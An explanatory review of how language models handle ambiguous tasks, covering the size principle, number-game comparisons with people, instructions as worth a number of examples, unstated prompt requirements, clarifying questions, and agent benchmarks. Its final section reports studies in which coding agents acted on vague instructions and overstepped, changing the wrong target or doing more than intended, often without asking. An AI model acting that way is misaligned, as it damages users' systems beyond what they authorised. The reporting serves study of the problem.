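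The calculation depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose instead that one person picks numbers from 1 to 100 without regard to the concept, and a second person says whether each one belongs. The first four numbers are 16, 8, 2 and 64, and the answer is "yes" each time. Those answers are certain whether the concept is "even numbers" or "powers of two", so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. It's a striking coincidence that all four numbers are powers of two, but the first person's picks didn't depend on the concept. In the earlier formula, p(input | task) is now the same for both tasks and cancels out.

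Labelled examples are often of this second kind, as AmbiBench's were, and the size principle then gives no reason to prefer one feature.

Prompts that people write can be of either kind. Suppose a user wants a model to find messages from angry customers and pastes in four of them, all of which ask for a refund. If the user picked angry messages at random and half of all angry messages ask for refunds, the chance that all four would do so is 1 in 16. That favours the narrower task "find angry refund requests" by 16 to 1. But if the user labelled the four most recent messages in the inbox, the same four messages are no evidence of which task was meant. A model that sees only the prompt usually can't tell how the user chose the examples.

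There is fairly broad evidence that people give more weight to smaller categories. Peterson and Griffiths (2017) tested this in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, using people's ratings of how similar things are. If people do this, a property that two things share should add more to their similarity when few other things have it. They found the expected negative correlation between how many things have a property and how much it adds to similarity in 31 of 32 sets of words and in all five sets of pictures. The correlations were moderate on average, and many of those in the smaller sets of words were not statistically significant on their own.

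This doesn't show that people reason about how someone chose the examples. Peterson and Griffiths describe an earlier derivation by Navarro and Perfors in which the same pattern arises without random sampling. The learner just has to favour properties that belong only to similar things. People might therefore favour the smaller concept out of habit, even when the choice of examples gives them no reason to.

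### The number game in people and models

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, December 2025) compared people's answers in the number game with those of o1-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. The human answers came from an existing dataset with 255 sets of one to four example numbers. At least nine people had judged whether each target number belonged to the same concept as the examples. The researchers asked o1-mini about every number from 1 to 100 for each set, repeated this ten times, and averaged the answers.

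The researchers compared people and o1-mini with a Bayesian model that considers both mathematical concepts, such as even numbers or primes, and intervals, such as 20 to 30, which capture the idea that nearby numbers belong together. The model applies the size principle and then averages over all the concepts that remain plausible. The researchers also tried versions of the model with parts removed. The table shows how far each version's answers were from those of people and of o1-mini, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

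| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with equal weight on rules and intervals | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Settings fitted to each | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Using only the most probable concept | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Without a prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

People and o1-mini differed most after a single example. Given only the number 15, people thought that nearby numbers and multiples of five might also belong, while o1-mini mostly accepted 15 and rejected everything else. O1-mini's answers look like the size principle applied without a prior, and the version without a prior explains them well. That version picks whichever concept makes the examples most probable, which for a single number is the concept containing only that number.

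With three examples, both people and o1-mini mostly settled on mathematical rules. With four, o1-mini was about as close to the standard Bayesian model as people were. Both also favoured rules over intervals. In the fitted versions of the model, the weight on rules was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, which left no weight on intervals for o1-mini. Unlike o1-mini, people were willing to include a number just because it was close to the examples. When the examples were 10 and 3, people's ratings fell gradually for numbers further away, but o1-mini's did not.

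The human data support the size principle less than its reputation suggests. Removing the principle from the standard model brought it slightly closer to people's answers, reducing the distance from 0.36 to 0.33, though the fitted version, which keeps the principle, was closer still. The main difference between people and o1-mini seems to be that people had a useful prior and o1-mini did not.

Part of the difference may come from averaging, because nine people are likely to vary much more than ten runs of one model. If half of the people who saw 16 thought of powers of two and the other half thought of numbers near 16, the average would look like one person weighing both. The averages therefore can't show that any individual was uncertain between concepts, but they do show that people as a group considered possibilities that o1-mini ignored.

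Other language models don't all behave like o1-mini. DeepSeek-V3 also rarely went beyond the numbers it was shown, but an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 often accepted nearly every number. Ellis found that GPT-4's answers were also "decidedly different from humans", but pointed out that this doesn't make them wrong, since nothing in the game determines whether 30 belongs with 60.

It is harder to say how closely the assumptions of models and people match for text. Si and colleagues did not test whether people share the models' preference for sentiment, though most people probably would. AmbiBench's small sample of human answers suggests that people and models may treat negation differently.

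Ellis also showed that a system can learn people's assumptions in the number game. A language model proposed up to 100 concepts in plain English for each set of examples, and a separate program weighed them using the size principle and a prior. The system matched people's ratings fairly well with a prior taken from an ordinary pretrained model, and very closely when Ellis fitted the prior to human judgments.

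## What a written instruction adds and what it leaves open

A user who doesn't want to depend on a model's assumptions can state the task in words. In AmbiBench, naming the category that mattered brought people and the two best models close to perfect scores. In Bayesian terms, an instruction changes how probable each task is before the model sees any examples. "Sort by shape" puts nearly all the probability on one task, while "sort these sensibly" barely changes the probabilities.

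How much a learner should gain from an instruction depends on its specificity and its reliability, which Nguyen and colleagues distinguish. Specificity is how little uncertainty the instruction leaves about the task, assuming it concerns the right task. Reliability is the probability that this assumption is true. For example, a ten-step checklist from last year's project is very specific but may belong to a different task, while "Be helpful" certainly applies to the current task but adds almost nothing.

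### Counting an instruction in examples

Nobody can read either property off an English sentence as a number. Nguyen and colleagues therefore worked mainly with linear regression, where they could set both exactly. An input is a list of five numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of them plus random noise:

```
y = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3 + w4·x4 + w5·x5 + noise
```

The task is the five coefficients, w1 to w5. Without a description, each coefficient comes from a bell curve centred on zero with variance 10. The noise has variance 1. A description supplies a guess for all five coefficients. If it concerns the right task, the true coefficients lie around the guesses with standard deviation τ, and the specificity is c = 1/τ². If it concerns another task, the guesses have nothing to do with the truth. For a description with reliability p, the learner's prior becomes:

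```
p × (narrow prior around the guesses) + (1 − p) × (original broad prior)
```

The effective sample size of a description is the number of extra examples that would do as much good. Let R_base(t) be the average squared error after t examples without the description, and R_desc(n) the error after n examples with it. Then:

```
ESS = n* − n,   where R_base(n*) = R_desc(n)
```

If ten examples and a description together give the same error as thirty examples alone, the description is worth twenty examples.

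If a description has τ = 0.1, so that c = 100, and certainly concerns the right task, the learner's error before any examples is 5/100, or 0.05. Without the description, a learner that starts out knowing almost nothing has an error of 5/(t − 6) after t examples, which reaches 0.05 at t = 106. In general, such a description is worth about c + d + 1 examples, where d is the number of coefficients (here 5).

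The table gives the value, in examples, of three descriptions with τ = 0.1, assuming an ideal Bayesian learner.

| Description | Before any examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| All five coefficients, certainly relevant | 106 | 103 |
| All five coefficients, 10% chance of being irrelevant | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Three of the five coefficients, certainly relevant | 3.2 | 44.0 |

A 10% doubt removes nearly all of the description's initial value. With no examples, the learner has no way to check whether the description applies, so the best it can do is shrink every guess by a tenth. Its error is then:

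```
5 × [(1 − 0.9²) × 10 + 0.9² × 0.01] = 9.54
```

Almost all of this comes from the first term, which doesn't depend on τ, so a more precise description would barely help. About five examples reduce the error as much as the description does, because each one determines roughly one more of the five unknowns.

The 4.7 figure partly reflects the choice of squared error, which lets rare large errors dominate the average. The description is right in nine cases out of ten, and in those cases a learner that trusted it would be almost exactly right too. Its average error would be only about 5% above the ideal learner's. Someone who cares how often the output is nearly perfect would value this description far above five examples, but someone who can't tolerate a large error in the one case in ten when the description is wrong would not.

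Examples restore the description's value because they let the learner check the guesses. The first few hardly help, since fewer than five examples can't determine five coefficients, but after eight the description is worth 18.5 examples. Once the examples agree with the guesses, the learner can use the guesses at their full precision.

Unreliability differs from vagueness in this respect. A vague description that is certainly relevant, with c of about 0.52, is also worth 4.7 examples at the start. After 100 examples it is worth 0.45 examples, because it had no precision to recover.

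The partial description is the closest of the three descriptions to an ordinary instruction. It gives three coefficients almost exactly and leaves two open, and those two account for nearly all the remaining error. A description of four coefficients is worth only 4.6 examples at first, and adding the fifth raises that to 106. So one missing detail can cancel most of the benefit of a careful description, at least when that detail matters as much as the others. As examples fill in what is missing, the precise part of the description becomes more useful.

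### How language models use a description

Nguyen and colleagues tested how close language models come to the ideal learner on a simpler problem, predicting the next number in a list drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60. The description was a sentence stating that this distribution's mean was itself drawn from a normal distribution with, for example, mean 510 and standard deviation 10. This pins down the mean as precisely as 36 examples would (60²/10²). In a second version, they added a sentence warning of a 10% chance that the description was wrong, and it was in fact irrelevant one time in ten.

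The table shows how many examples the description is worth to each learner, taking the median over prompts with one, two and four examples. "With reasoning" means the model could work through intermediate steps before answering.

| Learner | Certain, without reasoning | Certain, with reasoning | 10% doubt, without reasoning | 10% doubt, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal learner | 34.6 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
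| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 28 | not tested | 3.2 |

Without reasoning, the models made little use of the precision they were given. With reasoning, the best ones matched the ideal learner and relied less on a description when the examples contradicted it. A learner that never updated its trust in the doubtful description would have got a value of only 0.3 from it.

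The models' success when the description might be wrong depended on a detail that real prompts lack. In the warning, the researchers specified that if the description was wrong, the mean was equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 999. In another version, they put the chance of error at 50% and added only that the mean was otherwise "unknown". GPT-6 Sol then mostly gave the description a fixed weight of 50%, whatever the examples showed. Only 10% of its answers were close to the ideal ones, compared with 90% when the prompt specified the alternative. The ideal learner had to assume an alternative in this version, so the models' answers were not strictly mistakes, but they left evidence in the examples unused.

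When a model has no figure for how reliable a description is, it has to learn from training how much to rely on it. Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers on regression problems in which one description in ten was irrelevant. When they tested the transformers on descriptions that were always relevant, the transformers still discounted them and got only 60% of the available benefit before seeing any examples.

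### From regression to ordinary sentences

The exact figures are specific to this kind of regression, but the limit on how much an unreliable description can help does not depend on normal distributions. Under squared error, a description with a 10% chance of being irrelevant leaves at least 10% of the original error, however detailed it is. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an instruction that may be wrong should come with examples, so that the model can check it against them.

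That advice depends on how the inputs vary. In their problems, the inputs vary at random in every direction, so enough examples will always settle the task. But ordinary examples may never separate two tasks, as with anger and refunds. If an instruction is then taken to mean the wrong one, the examples can't reveal the mistake.

The model of relevance is also all or nothing, whereas an ordinary instruction is often right on most points and wrong on one. In regression, a small error in a coefficient matters little, but a program that sorts names by the wrong field isn't even approximately correct.

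Nguyen and colleagues used a message-sorting test that was closer to ordinary language. Each message had six yes-or-no properties, such as whether it contained a payment request or concerned travel. The filing rule used exactly two of these properties and sent a message to folder A only if both had the required values, so there were 60 possible rules. A note in plain English then narrowed down which rule was meant.

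A specific note gave one requirement in full and the name of the other property involved, which left two possible rules. For the ideal learner, this note was worth 3.7 examples at the start and 11.4 after two examples. With reasoning, it was worth 9.9 examples to Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 to GPT-6 Sol after two examples, so both models could use a description whose precision was not stated.

A broad note said only that travel was one of the two properties. It ruled out 40 of the 60 rules but was worth nothing before there were any examples. A quarter of the 60 rules put any given message in folder A, and so do a quarter of the remaining 20, so no prediction changes. After two examples, the note was worth 1.4. An instruction can therefore be true and informative about the task without changing any output until there are examples.

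### What prompts leave out

Most prompts for real applications resemble the partial description. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel assistant whose instructions cover tone, budgets and dietary restrictions. When a user asks for a week in China in July, the assistant may or may not mention visas and the weather, because the developer specified neither.

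To find out how often models meet requirements that the prompt doesn't state, the researchers drew up 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. Some came from published prompts, and a language model suggested others based on likely or observed failures. They kept those that at least one of three people considered important. Each prompt stated ten of a task's 20 requirements, and automatic checks measured how often the outputs met all 20. These checks agreed with human judges about 96% of the time.

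In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, but the average success rate was 22.6 percentage points lower for unstated requirements than for stated ones. Models guessed 70.7% of format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as a visa reminder.

A requirement needed only one annotator's support to make the list, and another developer might reasonably not want it, so failing to meet it is not always an error. The 41.1% measures agreement with a plausible set of wishes rather than with anyone's actual intention.

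The guesses were also unstable. A model's success on an unstated requirement varied with the rest of the prompt. After the researchers controlled for conflicts between requirements, the standard deviation across prompts was 7.9 points for unstated requirements and 0.8 for stated ones. Moving to a newer version of the same model lowered performance by more than 20 points on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost double the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o between May and August 2024 made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text, a quality that developers who had never asked for it would have had no reason to test for.

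Rephrasing an instruction can change a model's response even when the content seems the same. In the number-prediction problem, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the formal sentence with "about 510, give or take 10" or "510 ± 10". Haiku 5.5 then often repeated the suggested mean and ignored the examples, even in replies that included reasoning. The informal versions don't define a probability distribution, so there is no single right answer to compare the replies with. Still, a user would probably expect all the versions to have the same effect.

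A model may interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way each time, so asking it again will not reliably reveal that it guessed. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) describes an exercise that asks for the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the exercise's tests required the largest whole number.

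They measured how often this happens by having a model write ten programs for each of 378 short exercises and running each set of ten on the same inputs. With the original descriptions, all ten of GPT-4.1 mini's programs behaved identically and were wrong on 11% of the exercises. That share rose to 23% when the descriptions were ambiguous, 32% when they omitted a requirement and 50% when they contained a contradiction. No model could be expected to resolve a contradiction correctly, but when all ten programs agree, the user has no sign that the description contains one.

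### Can the author simply write a better prompt?

Much of the evidence supports stating requirements explicitly. In Yang and colleagues' study, models met 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt. Adding missing details also helps with real users' questions. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions with pictures from Korean online forums and rewrote each to include what the asker had left implicit. Scores rose by 8 to 22 points across six models. GPT-5's score rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, a bigger gain than it got from searching the web with the original question.

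Some of that gain came from added information as well as a clearer request. One asker posted a picture of three baby dragons and asked whether there were more. The rewritten question named the video game and the quest, which the model would otherwise have had to recognise.

The same caution applies to *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026). An imperfect automatic classifier judged between 16% and 53% of the questions in four standard tests to be underspecified. Rewriting those questions raised GPT-4o's score on one test from 37.0% to 57.3%. But the model that rewrote them had seen the expected answers, which can make a question easier to clarify, so the researchers treat the improvement as an upper bound.

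Stating everything also has a drawback, because models can miss some requirements in a long list. When Yang and colleagues put 19 requirements into one prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average and a smaller Llama model met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but the models just missed others. GPT-4o's compliance with a request to use analogies and examples fell by 81 points.

As the number of instructions grows, a model's chance of following all of them falls faster than its average accuracy on each one. If a model meets each of 19 requirements 85% of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets all 19 in about 5% of its outputs. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found in tests that accuracy on individual instructions stayed fairly high as their number grew, while the share of outputs that satisfied all of them kept falling.

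Newer models can probably handle longer lists of instructions, though probably not unlimited ones. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), a 2025 experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 models between 10 and 500 simple rules about which words to include. The strongest models' performance held steady up to a point and then declined more sharply.

Extra detail can even mislead a model. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) identified 47 contest programming problems that at least two models solved only after the researchers made the description vaguer, and on which no model did worse. Because the study compared ten models, a few of these cases could be luck.

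A shorter prompt can therefore be a better one. Yang and colleagues had a program search for the most useful subset of requirements to state, leaving out those that the model met by default. For the Llama model, this raised average success across all the requirements by 3.8 points and cut the prompts' length by more than 40%. The search has to be repeated for each new model because the defaults change. It also selects from an existing list of requirements, so it can't add one that nobody has thought of.

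Developers seem to be poor judges of what belongs on that list. Without being told, models already met 65.2% of the requirements taken from published prompts, compared with 41.1% of all requirements. Developers often write down conventional requirements, which a model would assume anyway, and easily overlook the conditional ones that models miss. Reading sample outputs catches only the common failures. If a travel assistant suggests something dangerous in one reply out of a hundred, a developer who reads twenty replies has an 18% chance of seeing it.

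Other omissions are things the writer doesn't yet know when writing the instruction. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI agent that searches the literature and writes reports. They compared the first and final versions of questions that the researchers had reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final version contained information missing from the first. Of those first versions, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or population, 37% lacked a technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. The researchers had chosen to revise all of these questions, so the figures don't show how often first attempts are incomplete.

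When Wen and colleagues removed such details from complete questions, the agents' reports covered less of what the original question required, but their citations were no less accurate. A reader could check every reference and still not notice that the report answered a broader question. Leaving out scope or terminology hurt the reports more than leaving out preferences. People new to a field can't include a technical term they haven't learned, though they can remember to give a date range.

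## Noticing the ambiguity and asking

When the examples and the prompt leave several tasks open, a model can ask the user instead of relying on its prior. To ask a useful question, it must represent more than one candidate task, notice where those tasks give different outputs, and choose a question whose answer will rule some of them out. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. If it considers only sorting by shape, it has no reason to ask about a blue square. Even a model that considers both shape and colour may ask about another red square, which both tasks would sort the same way.

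### Several classifiers from one small dataset

Finn and colleagues worked mainly on representing several tasks at once. They started from MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), an earlier method that is trained on many small tasks to find starting weights for new ones. From those weights, a few training steps on a handful of examples should produce a good classifier. But MAML always produces the same classifier from the same examples, so its output doesn't show whether other tasks would also have fitted them.

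Their version learns a range of starting weights, with an average and a spread for each weight. For a new task, it draws starting weights at random from the range and takes the usual few training steps, so each repetition can produce a different classifier. During practice, the method infers one range from the few training examples and another with the help of the test examples, and training penalises any difference between the two ranges. If the training examples fit several tasks, the first range has to stay wide enough to cover them.

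The main test used photographs of celebrities with attributes such as wearing a hat. Each practice task was to recognise people with a particular pair of attributes. The researchers then supplied five positive pictures that shared three attributes, and five negative ones. Any two of the three attributes explained the labels, so the examples fitted three tasks. The researchers sampled several classifiers, matched each to the task it fitted best, and counted how many of the three tasks had at least one classifier matched to them.

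| Method | Tasks covered, out of 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 1.00 | 89.0% |
| MAML with random noise in its training steps | 1.89 | 84.3% |
| Learned range, less varied setting | 1.59 | 88.3% |
| Learned range, more varied setting | 1.94 | 87.8% |

Adding noise to MAML produced almost as much variety as the learned range, but it lowered accuracy by nearly five points, compared with about one for the learned range. Even the best method missed one of the three tasks on average.

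Disagreement between the samples can also help choose what to ask. In another experiment, the model was given five points from a small part of a curve that might be a straight line or a wave. Each extra point was then taken where the model's sampled curves differed most. Its error fell much faster over the first one to three extra points than MAML's did. But MAML received randomly chosen points, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of better questions from that of a better model.

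### Asking for the labels a model is unsure of

A single classifier's confidence can also reveal ambiguity. Suppose a classifier has learned from red squares and blue circles and uses both shape and colour. It will classify another red square with high confidence, but a blue square's shape and colour will pull its output in opposite directions and lower its confidence. Low confidence can therefore identify the blue square as ambiguous without a list of candidate tasks.

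In the paper with the blue square, Tamkin and colleagues used this signal for active learning, in which the model chooses which examples a person should label. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on a small labelled set and applied it to a large pool of unlabelled inputs. A "least confidence" rule then picked the inputs for which the model's most probable label had the lowest probability:

```
next input = the x in the pool with the smallest  max p(y | x)
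```

They got labels for a batch of these inputs, added the batch to the training set, retrained the original pretrained model on the whole set, and repeated the process. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen inputs. The last column of the table shows the number of labels random choice needed to reach its final accuracy, divided by the number this method needed to reach the same accuracy.

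| Dataset | Task | Difficulty | Gain over random choice | Saving in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land bird or waterbird | Background matches the bird in 95% of training pictures | 11 points | 5 times |
| iWildCam | Species in wildlife-camera pictures | New camera locations | 9 points | 1.8 times |
| Treeperson | Whether a person is present | Buildings in 90% of training pictures with people, trees in 90% of those without | 2 points | 1.6 times |
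| Amazon | Star rating of a review | New reviewers | 1 point | 1.3 times |

In Waterbirds, accuracy rose by 25 points on pictures where the bird and background didn't match, which accounts for most of the gain. Only one training picture in twenty had this mismatch, so random selection rarely picked one. The least-confidence rule picked them far more often, although nobody had told the model that backgrounds mattered. In the Amazon reviews, the rule also favoured rare product categories, which were not marked in the model's input.

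The largest saving came from the most artificial dataset, which its designers made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. The savings on the other three were useful but much smaller.

Pretraining was essential in these experiments. When the researchers trained the same image networks from random weights, the least-confidence rule gave no benefit or did worse than random choice, even after they tried a range of settings. A network pretrained on a smaller collection of pictures also failed to beat random choice on iWildCam.

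They suggest that pretraining makes the relevant features easy to separate. To check this, they trained linear classifiers on the networks' internal representations to identify both the bird and the background. The classifiers did far better with the pretrained networks. This result fits the explanation but doesn't show that separable features caused the better choices. An untrained network may be uncertain about a picture simply because it hasn't yet learned to extract useful features from it.

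Low confidence is only a rough sign of ambiguity. A blurred photograph can also cause it, and a model with a strong bias toward one feature may be confident even when the task is ambiguous. Active learning also needs a pool that includes examples that would settle which task was meant. A chatbot user usually has no such pool, so the model has to write its own question.

### Choosing a question by its expected information

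Kobalczyk and colleagues choose between possible questions by estimating how much each answer would reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. They measure uncertainty by entropy, here in bits:

```
expected gain(q) = H(now) − Σ p(answer) × H(after that answer)
```

Suppose four candidate tasks are equally likely, so the entropy is log2(4) = 2 bits. A question that splits them 2–2 leaves two tasks whatever the answer, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the question's expected gain is 1 bit.

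A question that splits them 1–3 settles the task a quarter of the time. Otherwise it leaves three tasks, or log2(3) = 1.585 bits. The expected gain is:

```
2 − (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.585) = 0.81 bits
```

With four tasks, the difference is small. Two questions that each split the remaining tasks evenly always identify the right one, while asking about one task at a time takes 2.25 questions on average. With 1,024 tasks, even splits take ten questions, and asking about one task at a time takes about 512 on average.

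A yes-or-no question that splits the tasks into equal halves is best when the tasks are equally likely. If one task has a probability of 70% and the other three have 10% each, asking about the likely one gains 0.88 bits, while splitting the tasks 2–2 gains only 0.72 bits.

Kobalczyk and colleagues give an example of an ambiguous programming exercise: write a function that removes every element that occurs more than once in a list. The function might keep one copy of a repeated number or remove all the copies. Asking what it should return for [1, 2, 3] wouldn't show which version was meant, because both return the same list. Asking about [4, 4, 3] would, because the first version returns [4, 3] and the second returns [3].

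Their method has a language model generate possible solutions and five possible questions. The method then works out what the answer to each question would be under each solution, treats the solutions as equally likely, and asks the question with the highest expected gain. It adds the user's answer to the requirements and starts again. The researchers expected models to be better at producing solutions than at thinking up good questions, so the method uses the solutions to choose which question to ask.

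They tested it on a guessing game in which the model could ask ten yes-or-no questions about an animal. The final score ranged from 0, when the right animal was missing from the model's ten guesses, to 10, when it came first. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, scored 6.2 with this method and 4.9 when it asked the question it thought best. GPT-4o mini, a more capable model, scored 6.8 and 5.5. But when GPT-4o mini wrote five questions and picked one itself, it scored 6.6, so most of its gain came from having several questions to choose from.

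Scores fell when the model's own probabilities for the animals were used instead of treating every animal as equally likely. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's prior was a poor guide to which animal the other player had in mind. But the 15 animals in the test included a pangolin and an emperor scorpion, so a prior that favoured familiar animals was bound to do badly. Such a prior might do better with real users, who often want something common.

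In the programming tests, a yes-or-no question asked whether a proposed output was right for a given input. An open question gave only the input and asked for the output. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed hidden tests after four questions. HumanEval contains fairly simple exercises, and APPS contains harder competition problems.

| Exercises and model | No questions | Yes-or-no, unselected | Yes-or-no, selected | Open, unselected | Open, selected |
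|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44–47 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o mini | 70–71 | 79.6 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| APPS, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31–33 | 62.4 | 71.3 | 69.7 | 77.3 |
| APPS, GPT-4o mini | 35–36 | 62.9 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 87.2 |

Asking any questions helped most, and selecting them by expected gain usually helped further. Some of the improvement came from removing ordinary bugs rather than resolving ambiguity, because the method discarded every program that contradicted an answer. The answers were always right because they came from running the reference program. A real user might make a mistake, or not know what the function should do with an empty list.

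### When all the samples agree

Kobalczyk and colleagues left open how a model should decide that a request is ambiguous. One popular approach is to have the model answer the request several times. The system asks a question if the answers differ and goes ahead otherwise.

The July 2026 study by Richter and Papadakis compared ten programs for each exercise, and this check often failed. When the descriptions were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, all ten behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the exercises, depending on the model and the defect. With 25 programs, the range was 24% to 62%.

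Some of this agreement was harmless because the programs all followed the intended reading, but often all ten shared a wrong one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, disagreement was still 2.8 times as common with the defective descriptions, so it probably indicates a problem. Agreement is weak evidence that the request was clear.

Taking more samples can reveal only readings that the model sometimes adopts. If it adopts a reading 5% of the time, ten samples have a 60% chance of missing it. It takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of catching a reading that the model adopts 1% of the time. Richter and Papadakis put the cost of taking that many samples for each of 378 exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at over $391, or about a dollar per exercise.

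They also simulated the whole process. GPT-4.1 mini asked questions whenever its programs disagreed, and another model that knew the intended program answered them. The share of ambiguous exercises solved rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one round and eventually to 51.3%. GPT-4.1 mini solved 75.8% of the original exercises, so the questions closed a little over a third of the gap caused by the ambiguity.

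By the end, the programs for each exercise agreed with one another, but for 48.7% of exercises they agreed on a wrong answer. Part of the reason is that the questions came from differences between the programs. If two programs share a basic misunderstanding and differ only in how they handle an empty list, the question will be about the empty list.

### Training a model to list the readings

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) trains a model to list the possible readings of an ambiguous request in one response, with an answer to each. For example, a request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" could apply the budget to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers. The model gives a database query for each reading, and the user picks one.

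The researchers used reinforcement learning. For ambiguous questions, the reward was the share of the correct answers that the response included. For clear questions, it was the share of the response's answers that were correct, which discouraged invented alternatives. The training data needed several correct answers to each ambiguous question, but nobody had to write out the possible interpretations.

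The table shows the percentage of ambiguous questions for which each model found every correct answer. It compares a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, before and after training, to a much larger Qwen3 model that was only instructed to list the readings.

| Test | Small model, instructions only | Large model, instructions only | Small model, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries (Ambrosia) | 3.8 | 18.3 | 74.1 |
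| Questions about a passage (Abg-CoQA) | 45.5 | 45.5 | 61.0 |
| Database queries from a different collection (AmbiQT) | 9.3 | 38.2 | 49.1 |

The small model had trained on Ambrosia before the AmbiQT test, so the last row suggests that it learned more than patterns specific to one dataset. A model with ordinary fine-tuning on the correct readings and answers did well on Ambrosia, finding every answer for 58.8% of questions, but did so for only 9.1% on AmbiQT. Saparina and Lapata also found that sampling the model repeatedly didn't recover the readings as well as their training did, which fits what Richter and Papadakis found about repeated samples.

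The trained model often listed readings that the question didn't support. On clear questions about a passage, only 40.7% of its answers were correct, compared with 40.6% before training, even though the reward had penalised extra answers. On clear database questions, the figure was 74.7%. Saparina and Lapata argue that extra readings are preferable to a silent wrong guess when safety matters. That seems right for a short list that a user can scan, but less so for a long report. A list also doesn't solve the problem for an agent that has to act, since it can't both delete a branch of a project and keep it.

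### What agents do with incomplete instructions

An agent can run commands, edit files and send messages, so a wrong guess can do damage before anyone sees it. Three studies from 2026 tested whether agents stop to ask.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a benchmark called UnderSpecBench. It contains 69 kinds of task involved in releasing and running software, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. The researchers wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each task, 2,208 in all. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and how far the damage from a mistake would spread. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same.

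The researchers tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The agents could act without confirmation, and automatic checks recorded what they changed. A run was a "safe success" if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more. It "overstepped" if the agent changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Overstepped | Asked a question |
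|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

These percentages are shares of all runs. The paper's headline figure is that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps because it nearly always acted.

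Vaguely described targets caused the most harm. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe successes. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were. No agent could reliably pick the right target from such a description, so the low success rate matters less than how often agents acted anyway, which was in 59.5% of the runs with these descriptions.

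Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but the possible damage barely affected whether they acted. They went ahead in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have been contained and in 64.0% when it would have spread to shared or live systems. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent has an obvious question to ask when the target is missing, while the risk of serious damage doesn't point to any missing fact.

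Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in OpenAI's own harness as in OpenCode, perhaps because OpenAI's harness gives the model an explicit way to ask the user.

*AM-Bench*, from October 2026, compares different kinds of gap in task instructions. It has 48 tasks, each with a full version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The context is information such as which data source to use, and the constraints are rules about what the agent may do. Testing five models in each of four harnesses, with three repetitions, gave 20,160 runs. To succeed, an agent had to complete the task and obey every constraint in the full version, including any missing from the version it was given.

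Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated how well the agents would have done with answers. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. The last column of the table gives that estimate. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
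|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | not applicable |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
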